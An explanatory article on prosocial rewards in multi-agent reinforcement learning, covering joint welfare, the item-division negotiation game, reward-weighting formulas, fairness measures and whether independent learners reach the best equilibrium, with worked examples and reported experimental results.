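# Prosocial rewards for learning agents: joint welfare, information pooling and communication

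## Learning agents, joint welfare and private information

A prosocial reward rewards a learning agent for other agents' gains as well as its own. Researchers use such rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The aim is to steer agents towards results that are good for the group, in settings where agents rewarded only for their own scores might do worse. The best result often also depends on information that is split among the agents. For instance, two negotiators may each know only their own preferences. Researchers studying negotiation games, artificial languages and, more recently, teams of language models have not settled whether rewarding agents for the group's gains is enough to make them share such information.

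### Policies, rewards and independent learning

An agent in this field is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that the agent receives as a result of what happens, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. One common training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more probable when a positive reward followed it, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, their survey of agents that develop their own codes. The agent can be a small neural network that starts untrained, or a large language model. For language models, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a set-up in which the prompt is the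 observation and the complete response is one action.

The simplest way to train several agents at once is independent learning, in which each agent updates its own policy from its own experience and treats the others as part of its environment. Much of the appeal is that it can use any single-agent method. If the other agents' policies were fixed, each agent would face an ordinary learning problem with a stable best answer. But the others are learning too, so an action that brought a high reward early in training may bring a low one later. Amato notes that independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the long-run reward of its own actions, may never converge for this reason, although it can also perform well in practice.

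### Joint welfare and equilibrium

Joint welfare is the sum of all agents' individual rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calls this measure "social welfare" and adds up every agent's reward over every time step. The joint-welfare optimum is the outcome with the highest sum, given the agents' combined information. The sum ignores how rewards are distributed, so 10 points for one agent and none for the other counts the same as 5 each. Some researchers prefer an egalitarian measure, which scores an outcome by the reward of its worst-off agent.

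Agents that learn from selfish rewards, which count only each agent's own gain, can miss the joint-welfare optimum even when they all learn perfectly well. The standard explanation uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Its joint welfare is 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

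Now suppose that each player's reward were the total of both players' points. Cooperating would then earn more than defecting, by 6 to 5 against a cooperator and by 5 to 2 against a defector, so mutual cooperation would be the only equilibrium. In this fully prosocial case, every agent trains on the same joint reward, called a team reward.

The prisoner's dilemma is unusual in having only one equilibrium. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria, each with a joint welfare of 3. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random and often miss each other, so their joint welfare is only about 1.33. We can therefore learn little about how well two learners have done from the fact that they reached an equilibrium.

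### The item-division game

Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied prosocial and selfish agents in a game about dividing items. In each round, both agents see a pool of three item types, with 0 to 5 units of each. Each agent is also told how many points, from 0 to 10, one unit of each type is worth to it. Its partner never sees these values, so they are private information.

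The agents then take turns either accepting the partner's last proposal, which ends the round, or proposing their own division. The turn limit is random, between 4 and 10, and if neither agent accepts a proposal within it, both get nothing. Lazaridou and Baroni describe the game as a multi-turn version of the ultimatum game, a classic experiment in which one player offers a split and the other can only accept or reject it.

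The game is based on a task for people. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of online workers to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English, again with hidden values and no points for failing to agree. Some of the rules differ. Each pool held 5 to 7 items, and the whole pool was always worth 10 points to each person, so both scored on the same scale. When one person declared a deal, both separately entered the split they thought they had agreed on, and both scored zero if their entries conflicted.

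The task was not trivial even for people with a full human language available. They reached agreement in 80.1% of the 5,808 dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected. Of the agreed deals, 76.9% were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could have scored more without the other scoring less.

Researchers still test and train language models on close variants of the game. *MASTraceBench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of language-model agents, includes a version with private values, alternating proposals and a payoff of zero for both sides if they reach no deal before the rounds run out. *IB-RL* (2026) trains negotiators on a version of the books-and-hats task with a purely selfish reward, and describes the role in its prompt as "not rewarded for total welfare".

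### One division worked by hand

For example, agents A and B might divide a pool of four books, five hats and one ball. A values each book at 1, each hat at 7 and the ball at 9. B values each book at 7, each hat at 0 and the ball at 10. There are 60 ways to divide the pool (five ways to split the books, six for the hats, two for the ball), and a few of them are enough to show how the totals behave.

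| Division | A's points | B's points | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes everything | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| B takes everything | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Five items each: A gets 2 books and 3 hats, B gets the rest | 23 | 24 | 47 |
| A gets the hats and the ball, B gets the books | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| A gets the hats, B gets the books and the ball | 35 | 38 | 73 |

The last row is the joint-welfare optimum. Points add across items, so the total is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more. A type with n units, worth a per unit to one agent and b to the other, contributes n × max(a, b) to the total. Here the total is 4 × 7 + 5 × 7 + 1 × 10 = 73.

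Splitting the items evenly by number gives the group a slightly lower total than giving A everything, because two hats go to an agent that has no use for them and two books go to an agent that barely wants them. The table also shows that a Pareto-optimal allocation doesn't always maximize joint welfare. Giving A everything is Pareto optimal, because A values every item at least a little and would lose something in any transfer to B, but the total is 25 points below the best possible.

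In this draw, the division with the highest total is also good for both agents. B gets everything it values, and A gets 35 of its possible 48. No other division leaves the worse-off agent with more than 35. This outcome depends on the draw. If A valued every item at 10 and B valued every item at 1, the joint-welfare optimum would give A everything and B nothing. B would have no reason to accept that deal over letting time run out unless it had a team reward instead of a selfish one.

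The ball is worth 9 points to A, so a selfish A should hold out for it. Giving it to B, who values it at 10, raises joint welfare by one point, but A can do this deliberately only if its reward counts B's gain and it has some way of telling what the ball is worth to B. If B valued the ball at 8, A should keep it to maximize joint welfare. A prosocial reward gives A a motive to consider B's gain, but the information about B's value has to come from B. Information pooling means combining private information in this way so that a decision can use all of it.

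### Proposals and cheap talk

B can reveal its values through its proposals or through messages. An agent that keeps asking for all the books and never for a hat probably values books. A proposal also has consequences, because the partner may accept it. For messages, Cao and colleagues gave the agents a separate channel for sending symbols that had no meaning at the start of training. These messages are cheap talk, which Lazaridou and Baroni define as messages that carry no penalty, do not commit the sender to anything and cannot be checked. B could signal that the ball is worth 10 whatever its true value.

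A small example from Garrido-Merchán shows how cheap talk can raise both agents' rewards. One agent sees which of two equally likely states the world is in. The other has to pick the action that matches the state, and both earn 1 if it does. Without messages, the second agent can only guess, so each earns 0.5 on average. If the first agent sends a different symbol for each state and the second acts on it, each earns 1, and these strategies form an equilibrium.

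The same game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, because the listener would ignore informative messages and has nothing to learn from the current ones. This equilibrium exists even though the two agents' interests coincide completely.

### The claim about communication

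Cao and colleagues argued that a reward which sums both agents' points "aligns exactly" with finding the best joint allocation. They also held that, because each agent sees only its own values, such a reward has an "in-built bias towards communication". The ball in the worked example fits this reasoning well, but the reasoning combines three questions that can have different answers: whether agents reach the joint-welfare optimum, whether the optimum needs pooled information, and whether agents come to exchange that information.

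An exactly aligned reward guarantees that no division can score higher than the best joint allocation, but it does not guarantee that two agents learning separately will find that allocation. They may settle where neither can improve the result by changing strategy alone, even though they could improve it by changing together. They must also agree in time, because a pair that understands the items perfectly but never accepts a proposal earns nothing.

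The need for pooled information varies a good deal from one draw to the next. If A alone decided the division above without knowing B's values, and treated each of them as 5, the middle of the range, A would give up the books and keep the hats and the ball, for a total of 72 out of 73. If B decided by the same rule, it would keep the books and the ball, give away the hats, and reach 73. Communication therefore adds at most one point in this draw. The rule does much worse if the pool is the same but A values every item at 6 and B values every item at 10, because A would then keep all ten items for 60 points when 100 were available. Cao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a shortcut without communication can do well. Amato reports a general theoretical result in favour of sharing: when messages are instant, free and noiseless, sharing all observations at every step is an optimal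 policy for a team with a joint reward. The result does not give the size of the gain, which may be 40 points or none.

Even when messages would help, a prosocial reward alone does not give them meaning. The agents must settle on the same code while both are still learning, and babbling remains a stable outcome. Lazaridou and Baroni report that the prosocial agents in the 2018 experiments learned to use the symbol channel, but the selfish ones did not. They also warn that agents can pass information through the number of turns they take before ending the game, whatever the symbols contain. A pair may therefore score well while exchanging very little information through the symbols.

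## How a prosocial reward is built

A designer who includes agent B's points in agent A's training reward has to decide how much they count. A general formula for two agents is αR_A + βR_B, where R_A and R_B are the points each agent earns and α and β are fixed weights. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* used two settings. Selfish agents had α = 1 and β = 0, while prosocial agents had α = β = 1, so their reward was the sum of both agents' points. Many settings lie between these two, and researchers write them in several notations.

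### Four ways to write the weights

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave agents the reward (1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward, where w is the prosocial weight. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1/2 both agents' rewards count equally, and at w = 1 only the partner's reward counts.

An agent with a weight w between 0 and 1/2 gives something up only if its partner gains sufficiently more than it loses. In the earlier worked example, A values a book at 1 and the ball at 9, while B values them at 7 and 10. Giving up a book raises A's reward when 7w > 1 − w, which means w must be above 1/8. For the ball, the threshold is 9/19, or about 0.47. With w = 0.2, A would prefer to give B the books and keep the hats and the ball, for a combined value of 72 out of a possible 73.

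Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly considered weights up to 1/2. Within that range, an agent accepts a loss only when its partner gains more than it loses, so every sacrifice raises joint welfare. With a higher weight, a sacrifice can lower joint welfare. For example, an agent with w = 0.9 would hand over a hat worth 7 to itself and only 1 to its partner, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 7, and the pair would lose 6 points.

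For larger groups, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) added η times the sum of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where η is the value of another agent's point relative to the agent's own. They tried values of η from 0 to 2 in two games with five agents, and 0.85 gave the best results in both.

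In a fourth version, reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a contract. Each agent receives s × its own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards. When s = 1/n, every agent receives 1/n of the total, which is equivalent to a team reward.

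| Formula | Weight on own reward | Weight on each other agent | Selfish | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αR_A + βR_B (two agents) | α | β | β = 0 | α = β |
| Prosocial weight (two agents) | 1 − w | w | w = 0 | w = 1/2 |
| Own reward plus η × the others' sum | 1 | η | η = 0 | η = 1 |
| Reward exchange | s | (1 − s)/(n − 1) | s = 1 | s = 1/n |

Multiplying an agent's whole reward by a positive number does not change which policy earns the most. Two formulas are therefore equivalent if they have the same ratio of the weight on another agent to the weight on the agent itself. This ratio, η, is β/α, w/(1 − w) or (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), depending on the notation. The best value in Jaques and colleagues' search, 0.85, corresponds to w = 0.46 in a two-agent game and to s = 0.23 in a group of five, where s = 0.2 gives the team reward.

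Reward exchange differs from the other three because it transfers reward between agents. With a prosocial reward, the designer adds a term to one agent's training signal and leaves the others' unchanged. In an exchange, whatever one agent gives away, another receives, so the total stays the same. An agent that gives away part of its reward also changes the recipients' incentives, because they now gain when it does well. The agents need a common unit of reward and a way to make the agreement binding. If they all use the same s, though, each faces the same learning problem as it would with an equivalent prosocial reward.

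### Sums, averages and units

A team reward can be the sum or the average of all agents' rewards. The average is the sum divided by the number of agents, so the same policies are best under both. The choice matters more when a designer mixes the team reward with an agent's own reward, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did in games with five players.

Suppose there are 100 agents, and an agent's own reward and the group term each get a weight of 1/2. If the group term is everyone's average, the agent's own points have a total weight of 0.505 and the other 99 agents' points have a combined weight of 0.495. If it is everyone's sum, those weights are 1 and 49.5, so the agent's own gains are only a small part of its reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the average for this reason. But with the average, each other agent has a weight of only 0.005, so an agent would take one point for itself even if another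 agent lost 100.

Adding rewards also assumes that a point means the same for every agent. If one agent's reward were in cents and another's in dollars, the sum would mostly track the first agent's. Designers therefore have to put rewards on a common scale before adding them, and the choice of scale can change which outcome has the highest total.

In the worked example, suppose that B valued the ball at 8 instead of 10. The whole pool would be worth 48 points to A and 36 to B. If the designer compares raw points, A should get the ball, because 9 is more than 8. But the designer might first divide each agent's points by what the whole pool is worth to that agent. The ball would then be worth 9/48, or 0.19, to A and 8/36, or 0.22, to B, so B should get it. Which division is better depends on whether the designer wants to give equal weight to each point or to each share of an agent's maximum.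 The two methods agree in the version that people played, where both players scored on the same scale.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* scaled its two rewards differently. It divided a selfish agent's points by the value of the whole pool to that agent, and the prosocial sum by the highest joint total available in that draw, which is 73 in the original example. Dividing the sum by a single number does not change how the possible splits rank within a draw. It does affect training across draws, because falling a tenth short of the highest total lowers the reward by the same amount whether the pool is small or large.

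### A public good with four players

The size of the prosocial part needed depends on the game. In a public-goods game, n players each have one dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by m, a number between 1 and n, and splits the result equally among the players. A player that contributes a dollar gets back m/n of it. With four players and m = 2, the contributor loses 50 cents and each of the other three gains 50 cents. The group is a dollar better off, but a selfish agent contributes nothing.

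Now let the players exchange rewards. For each dollar contributed, the contributor's reward changes by

s × (m/n − 1) + (1 − s) × m/n = m/n − s.

The first part is the share of the loss the contributor keeps, and the second is what it receives from the others' gains. The contributor therefore has a net gain when s is below m/n. With four players and m = 2, each player must keep less than half of its own reward for this to hold. At s = 0.4, the contributor bears 20 cents of the loss and receives 30 cents from the others, for a net gain of 10 cents.

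With eight players and the same multiplier, the limit falls by half, to 1/4. Part of this drop comes from the notation, since each player now divides what it gives away among seven others instead of three. In terms of η, a player must value a point for another player at more than 1/3 of a point of its own with four players, and more than 3/7 with eight.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with two multipliers, in which contributions up to a threshold earn a higher return than contributions above it. With four players and multipliers of 3 and 2, agents contribute up to the threshold when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and contribute everything when s is below 1/2. Cooperation can therefore rise in steps as sharing increases.

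### The self-interest level

The limit on s is the game's self-interest level. Willis and colleagues defined it in 2023 as the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. When the level is high, agents need to share only a little. In the public-goods game the level is m/n. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma it is 3/5, because cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 after the exchange and defecting against one earns 5s.

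In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, each agent's cooperation always raises the total reward. The level is therefore never below 1/n, because at s = 1/n every agent is maximizing that total and cooperation must be its best choice. The definition leaves out games in which the group does best if some agents cooperate and others don't. In one of the paper's three-player examples, the total is highest when exactly two cooperate. An equal exchange gives identical players identical incentives, so no value of s can make defecting best for one player and cooperating best for the other two. Unequal transfers can do this if the players agree on the roles beforehand, but at least one player then keeps no more than 3/11 of its own reward.

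Unequal transfers can also reduce how much players need to share. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and each can either take 1 point or give 3 points to the next player. In an equal exchange, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its rewards. But if each player shares only with the one whose choice affects it, each can keep 3/4.

The level also depends on the relative scale of the players' rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves it unchanged, but multiplying only one player's rewards changes it. In Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the level is 3/4 because defecting raises a player's reward by 1 point and lowers the other's by 3. If player 1's rewards triple, its defection raises its own reward by 3 and still lowers player 2's by 3. For cooperating to break even, player 1 can then keep at most half of its own reward and must receive half of player 2's.

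In a longer game with many possible policies, nobody can calculate the level by hand. In 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments:

- In Harvest, seven agents collect apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. A patch that they strip bare never recovers.
- In Cleanup, seven agents collect apples that grow only while a river is clean. Cleaning it earns nothing.
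- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that also reward others.

The researchers first trained agents with selfish rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. They then continued training the same policies while lowering s in nine steps, from a value where an agent's own points counted 20 times as much as another's to one where they counted equally. They started with selfish habits to make the test hard. If the agents still end up cooperating, learning can probably no longer get stuck at a selfish outcome.

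They trained five sets of agents in each game and looked for the value of s with the highest average total reward. Their estimate was the largest s whose average was not statistically worse than the highest average.

| Share kept (s) | Harvest: average total | Cleanup: average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. A team reward for seven agents corresponds to s = 0.14, so the agents could keep about twice that share. In terms of η, another agent's apple had to count for about 0.4 of one's own in Harvest and 0.5 in Cleanup. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents without the gradual steps, agents at the estimated level did slightly better than agents with a team reward. The researchers suggest that a larger individual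 share makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

The Harvest estimate looks firmer than the Cleanup one, because the total nearly doubles between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29. In Cleanup, the result for 0.29 was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06. The researchers used a threshold of 0.1, but with the more usual 0.05 they would have chosen 0.29. The method also compares agents with the best totals that training reached, which may be well below the joint-welfare optimum. In Harvest, one agent on its own collected more than all seven did together after training.

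In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help. Total reward was highest when one of the five agents followed the selfish policy, so the game did not meet the definition of a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the kind that rewards everyone.

### Totals and unequal results

After training with reward exchange in Cleanup, one of Willis and colleagues' agents became a full-time cleaner. It collected no apples but received a share of those the others collected. If a designer only adds the others' points to the training signal, the cleaner receives no such share, and its individual reward is zero however high the group's total is.

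Jaques and colleagues found this pattern when they trained five Cleanup agents on their own reward plus the others'. As expected, the agents collected more in total than selfish ones. But among all the settings the researchers tried, no solution with a total above 20 gave every agent a reward above zero. An apple adds the same amount to the sum whichever agent eats it, and an agent cannot collect apples while it is cleaning, so a strict division of labour does not lower the group's total. A related problem arose in Harvest, where a run could reach a high total because one agent had failed to learn to collect apples, leaving more for the rest. The researchers excluded such runs from their main results.

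A designer who objects to these outcomes can replace the sum with another welfare measure. The best-known alternative is the egalitarian measure, the minimum reward, which Willis and colleagues connect to the philosopher John Rawls. Nash welfare is a compromise that takes the geometric mean of the agents' rewards. For two agents, this is the square root of the product of their rewards, so it rises with the total but falls to zero if either gets nothing.

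Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a formula that covers all of these. The paper carries a 2022 conference date but went online only in July 2026. For two agents, the objective is

(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the minimum. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in their formula that happens at ρ = 1.)

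These measures can differ widely in the item-division game. Suppose there are ten items, each worth 10 points to A and 1 point to B.

| Objective | Items for A | A's points | B's points | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fairness formula, α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Nash welfare | 5 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Minimum | 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Maximizing the minimum reward raises B's result from 0 to 9 but lowers joint welfare by 81 points. Maximizing Nash welfare would split the items evenly here whatever scale A's points were on, because multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a constant multiplies the score of every division by the same factor. The choice of units therefore doesn't matter, but the group gets only 55 of the 100 available points.

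Changing the measure can also change how hard the game is for separate learners. With a team reward, mutual cooperation was the only equilibrium of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If both players instead receive the minimum of their two scores, mutual defection is an equilibrium again, because a player who switches to cooperation while the other defects lowers that minimum from 1 to 0.

Wei and colleagues tested their formula with two agents in Cleanup and Harvest. They applied it to each agent's total future reward, because two agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment. If the formula compared rewards step by step, almost every apple would count as an extreme inequality. In Cleanup, they used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, and made the cleaning action fail half the time.

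Over ten runs, the fairness-adjusted agents collected 0.31 apples per time step, compared with 0.18 for agents with an averaged team reward and 0.12 for selfish agents. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards and 0 means that one agent gets everything, the fairness-adjusted agents scored 0.77 and the team-reward agents 0.06. Both fairness-adjusted agents cleaned in nine of their ten runs, while in all ten team-reward runs one agent cleaned and the other collected the apples.

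The agents trained on the total reached a lower total than those trained with the fairness formula, so they must have stopped short of the joint-welfare optimum. The formula seems to have helped the agents learn as well as share. But Wei and colleagues chose α and ρ after a search, and a team reward has no such settings to adjust. For Harvest, they report a single random seed, in which agents collected 0.72 apples per step with the formula and 0.58 with the team reward. All methods produced fairly equal results in that game.

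They also varied the two settings separately in Cleanup. Lowering α, which sets the weight on the partner, from 0.9 to 0.1 produced more cleaning, but the agents' rewards became very unequal at the lowest values. Lowering ρ, the fairness setting, from 1 to −0.2 made rewards and work more equal but hardly changed the amount of cleaning.

### Prosocial agents that cannot see others' rewards

All of these formulas use the other agents' rewards. A designer running a simulation can look these up, but outside a simulation an agent may see only what others do. Jaques and colleagues' main proposal avoids this problem by rewarding an agent for influencing others' actions. In October 2026, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose) tested another approach, in which each agent estimates what it would have earned in the other's place.

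An agent first learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. During training it also receives the observations and actions of the other agents, but not their rewards. It applies its model to each of those records and keeps a running total for every agent. These estimates then replace the true rewards in a standard prosocial formula. Mohamed and colleagues tried three:

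- Benevolence adds a multiple of the others' average result.
- Social value orientation adds a multiple of cos φ × own result + sin φ × the others' average, where the angle φ sets the balance. The two parts have equal weight at 45 degrees.
- Inequity aversion subtracts one penalty for the average amount by which others are ahead, and another for the average amount by which the agent itself is ahead.

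The agent can add the result of the formula to its reward, or leave the reward alone and use the estimates to adjust how strongly each action changes its policy. In the second case, an action becomes more probable if, by the agent's own model, the others then fared better than expected. Some versions also include a look-ahead, an estimate of what the agent would go on to earn from the other's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though apples are about to grow.

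The researchers tested this on eight random seeds per game, after choosing the settings on separate seeds. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, one of the games, three agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave and earn 10 each, so the best total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the optimum, as did agents that saw the true rewards. However, the same agents lost points in every episode.

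In Cleanup with five agents, benevolent agents that saw the true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 in total, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The group's Nash welfare was only 70, although the average agent had about 300 apples. Agents that combined estimated rewards with inequity aversion and the look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Their Nash welfare was 270.

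Benevolent agents split into cleaners and eaters whether they added true or estimated rewards to their own. Among inequity-averse agents, those with estimates collected more than those with true rewards, and their poorest agent was more than twice as well off. But only the formula for the agents with estimates included the look-ahead, so we shouldn't conclude that hiding the true rewards made the agents fairer.

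The method worked less well in Harvest, where the reward models were least accurate. Benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust their policy updates collected twice as many apples in total as selfish agents, but agents that used the true rewards collected even more. Most of the extra apples went to a single agent. When the researchers limited each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares, the benevolent agents kept cooperating, while the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead stopped. The inequity-averse agents estimated current rewards as accurately as before, but their look-ahead failed because it compared positions on different parts of the map.

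The main experiments assume that the same events reward every agent equally. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version of Cleanup in which an apple was worth 2 points to two of the agents and 1 point to the rest. The other agents' models could not detect this difference. Agents that used estimated rewards still divided rewards more evenly than agents that used true rewards, with a similar total. But the agents that valued apples more did not get to eat noticeably more of them in either group.

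In the item-division game, the agents need to know how their values for the items differ. If A judged B's result by A's own values, each item would count the same whoever received it, so every division of the original pool would appear to be worth 48 points in total. A would then have no reason to prefer the best division to the worst. Training on the true sum corrects this because A's reward reflects what B actually gained, although that number is available only after the deal.

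## Whether separate learners reach the best joint outcome

Under a team reward, the best possible set of policies is always an equilibrium, but agents that learn separately may settle on a worse one.

### Why the optimum is an equilibrium

When agents share a team reward, any set of policies that earns the highest possible joint reward is a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could raise its own reward by changing its policy, it would also raise the joint reward above the maximum, which is impossible.

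Garrido-Merchán proves this for agents with private information too. Here "best" means the best the agents can do when each acts only on what it has observed, including any messages. That may be worse than the joint-welfare optimum, which uses everything the agents know between them.

The argument depends on each agent receiving the full team reward. If the prosocial weight is too small, mutual cooperation in the earlier prisoner's dilemma still has the highest total payoff but is not an equilibrium.

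An equilibrium under a team reward can still be far from the best joint outcome. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn nothing if both choose 0, a prize if both choose 1, and a penalty if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither will switch alone, however large the prize is, because that would bring the penalty.

The item-division game also has equilibria of this kind. Suppose A always opens with the division that looks best given its own values and rejects every counter-offer, while B accepts whatever A proposes. B cannot gain by bargaining because A would reject its proposals, and A cannot gain by considering counter-offers because B never makes any. In the draw where A valued every item at 6 and B valued every item at 10, this pair would earn 60 points out of a possible 100.

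### What the convergence theorems cover

In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley published a general account of potential games. These games have a single function of all the players' choices, called the potential, and whenever one player changes its own choice, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. A game with a team reward is the simplest case. The joint reward is itself the potential, so any agent that improves its own result also improves everyone else's.

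However, the potential does not always measure welfare. The prisoner's dilemma with selfish rewards is also a potential game. If the potential is set at 0 for mutual cooperation, it is 2 when one player defects and 3 when both do. Players who keep improving their own payoffs therefore move towards mutual defection.

Monderer and Shapley also studied fictitious play, in which each player counts how often the others have chosen each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities and picks the best reply. They proved that it converges to an equilibrium when all players have the same payoffs. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, extended the idea to agents that must learn the payoffs by trial and error. These agents also reach an equilibrium in a repeated game with a common reward, provided they keep trying every action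 but explore less and less over time.

In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for games with many states, where actions affect later states. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its own expected reward. In a potential game, these separate adjustments combine into a single step that increases the potential. At some point in training, the agents reach a set of policies from which none can gain more than a small amount ε by changing alone.

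The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε² if the agents know their gradients exactly, and as 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from samples. Halving ε multiplies the second bound by 64. Learning can be much faster in practice. In a game with eight agents, Leonardos and colleagues used a step size about 10,000 times larger than their theorem allows, and all ten runs reached the same equilibrium, which was a good one in that game.

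These theorems leave two gaps that matter for prosocial rewards. First, they don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Leonardos and colleagues note that it need not be the one with the highest potential, and they leave open how much worse than the social optimum the equilibria of such games can be. Second, the agents all observe the full state of the game, so none has private information.

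*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) relaxes the second assumption for games in which agents affect each other's rewards but not each other's situations. The item-division game falls outside this class, because one agent's acceptance ends the round for both. The method also requires agents to change their policies gradually. Suppose two agents earn a point for choosing the same symbol and start with different ones. If each switches fully to the best reply, they swap symbols and still don't match, and can keep swapping forever. Smaller steps avoid such cycles, but again the agents are only sure to reach an approximate equilibrium.

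### The Stag Hunt

A prosocial reward can affect which equilibrium agents reach. The standard example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. Suppose each player gets 2 if both hunt, a player who forages always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets −3. Even for selfish agents, both hunting (joint welfare 4) and both foraging (joint welfare 2) are equilibria.

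Let p be the probability that an agent's partner hunts. A selfish agent expects 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, from hunting and 1 from foraging. It therefore hunts only if p is above 0.8.

With a prosocial weight of 1/2, an agent's reward is the average of both players' points. The agent gets 2 if both hunt, 1 if both forage and −1 if their choices differ. Hunting now earns 3p − 1 on average and foraging earns 1 − 2p, so the threshold falls to 0.4. With a weight of w, the threshold in this game is 0.8 × (1 − w).

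Joint foraging is still an equilibrium, because an agent that starts to hunt alone lowers its reward from 1 to −1. A team reward removes this worse equilibrium only if the total rises when one agent switches to hunting alone. For example, suppose joint hunting gave each agent 4, joint foraging gave each agent 1, and a lone hunter got 0 while the forager got 3. The first agent to switch would then raise the total from 2 to 3.

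In the original game, the result depends on what the agents initially believe. Peysakhovich and Lerer described a simple model in which each agent has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the best action given that belief, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both agents start above their thresholds, both hunt and grow more confident. If both start below, both forage. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each belief changes. The table shows how often each case occurs if the starting beliefs are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

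| Agents | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| One selfish, one with w = 1/2 | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Both with w = 1/2 | 36% | 16% | 48% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points from which the pair is certain to forage. That agent needs less confidence to hunt, which gives its selfish partner a chance to learn that hunting is worthwhile. But the prosocial agent may lose confidence first if the partner takes too long to respond.

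### Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments

In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this pattern holds for every two-player Stag Hunt in which a player who forages does at least as well when the other hunts as when the other forages. Raising either player's prosocial weight increases the range of beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. At a high enough weight, hunting becomes the only stable result. That weight can be as high as 1, as in the game above, so the agent may have to ignore its own points.

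They then trained small learning agents on a version with the same payoffs of 2 and 1, varying the loss from hunting alone. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging when that loss was large. Making both agents prosocial helped them reach joint hunting, and making only one prosocial helped almost as much, but neither change guaranteed it.

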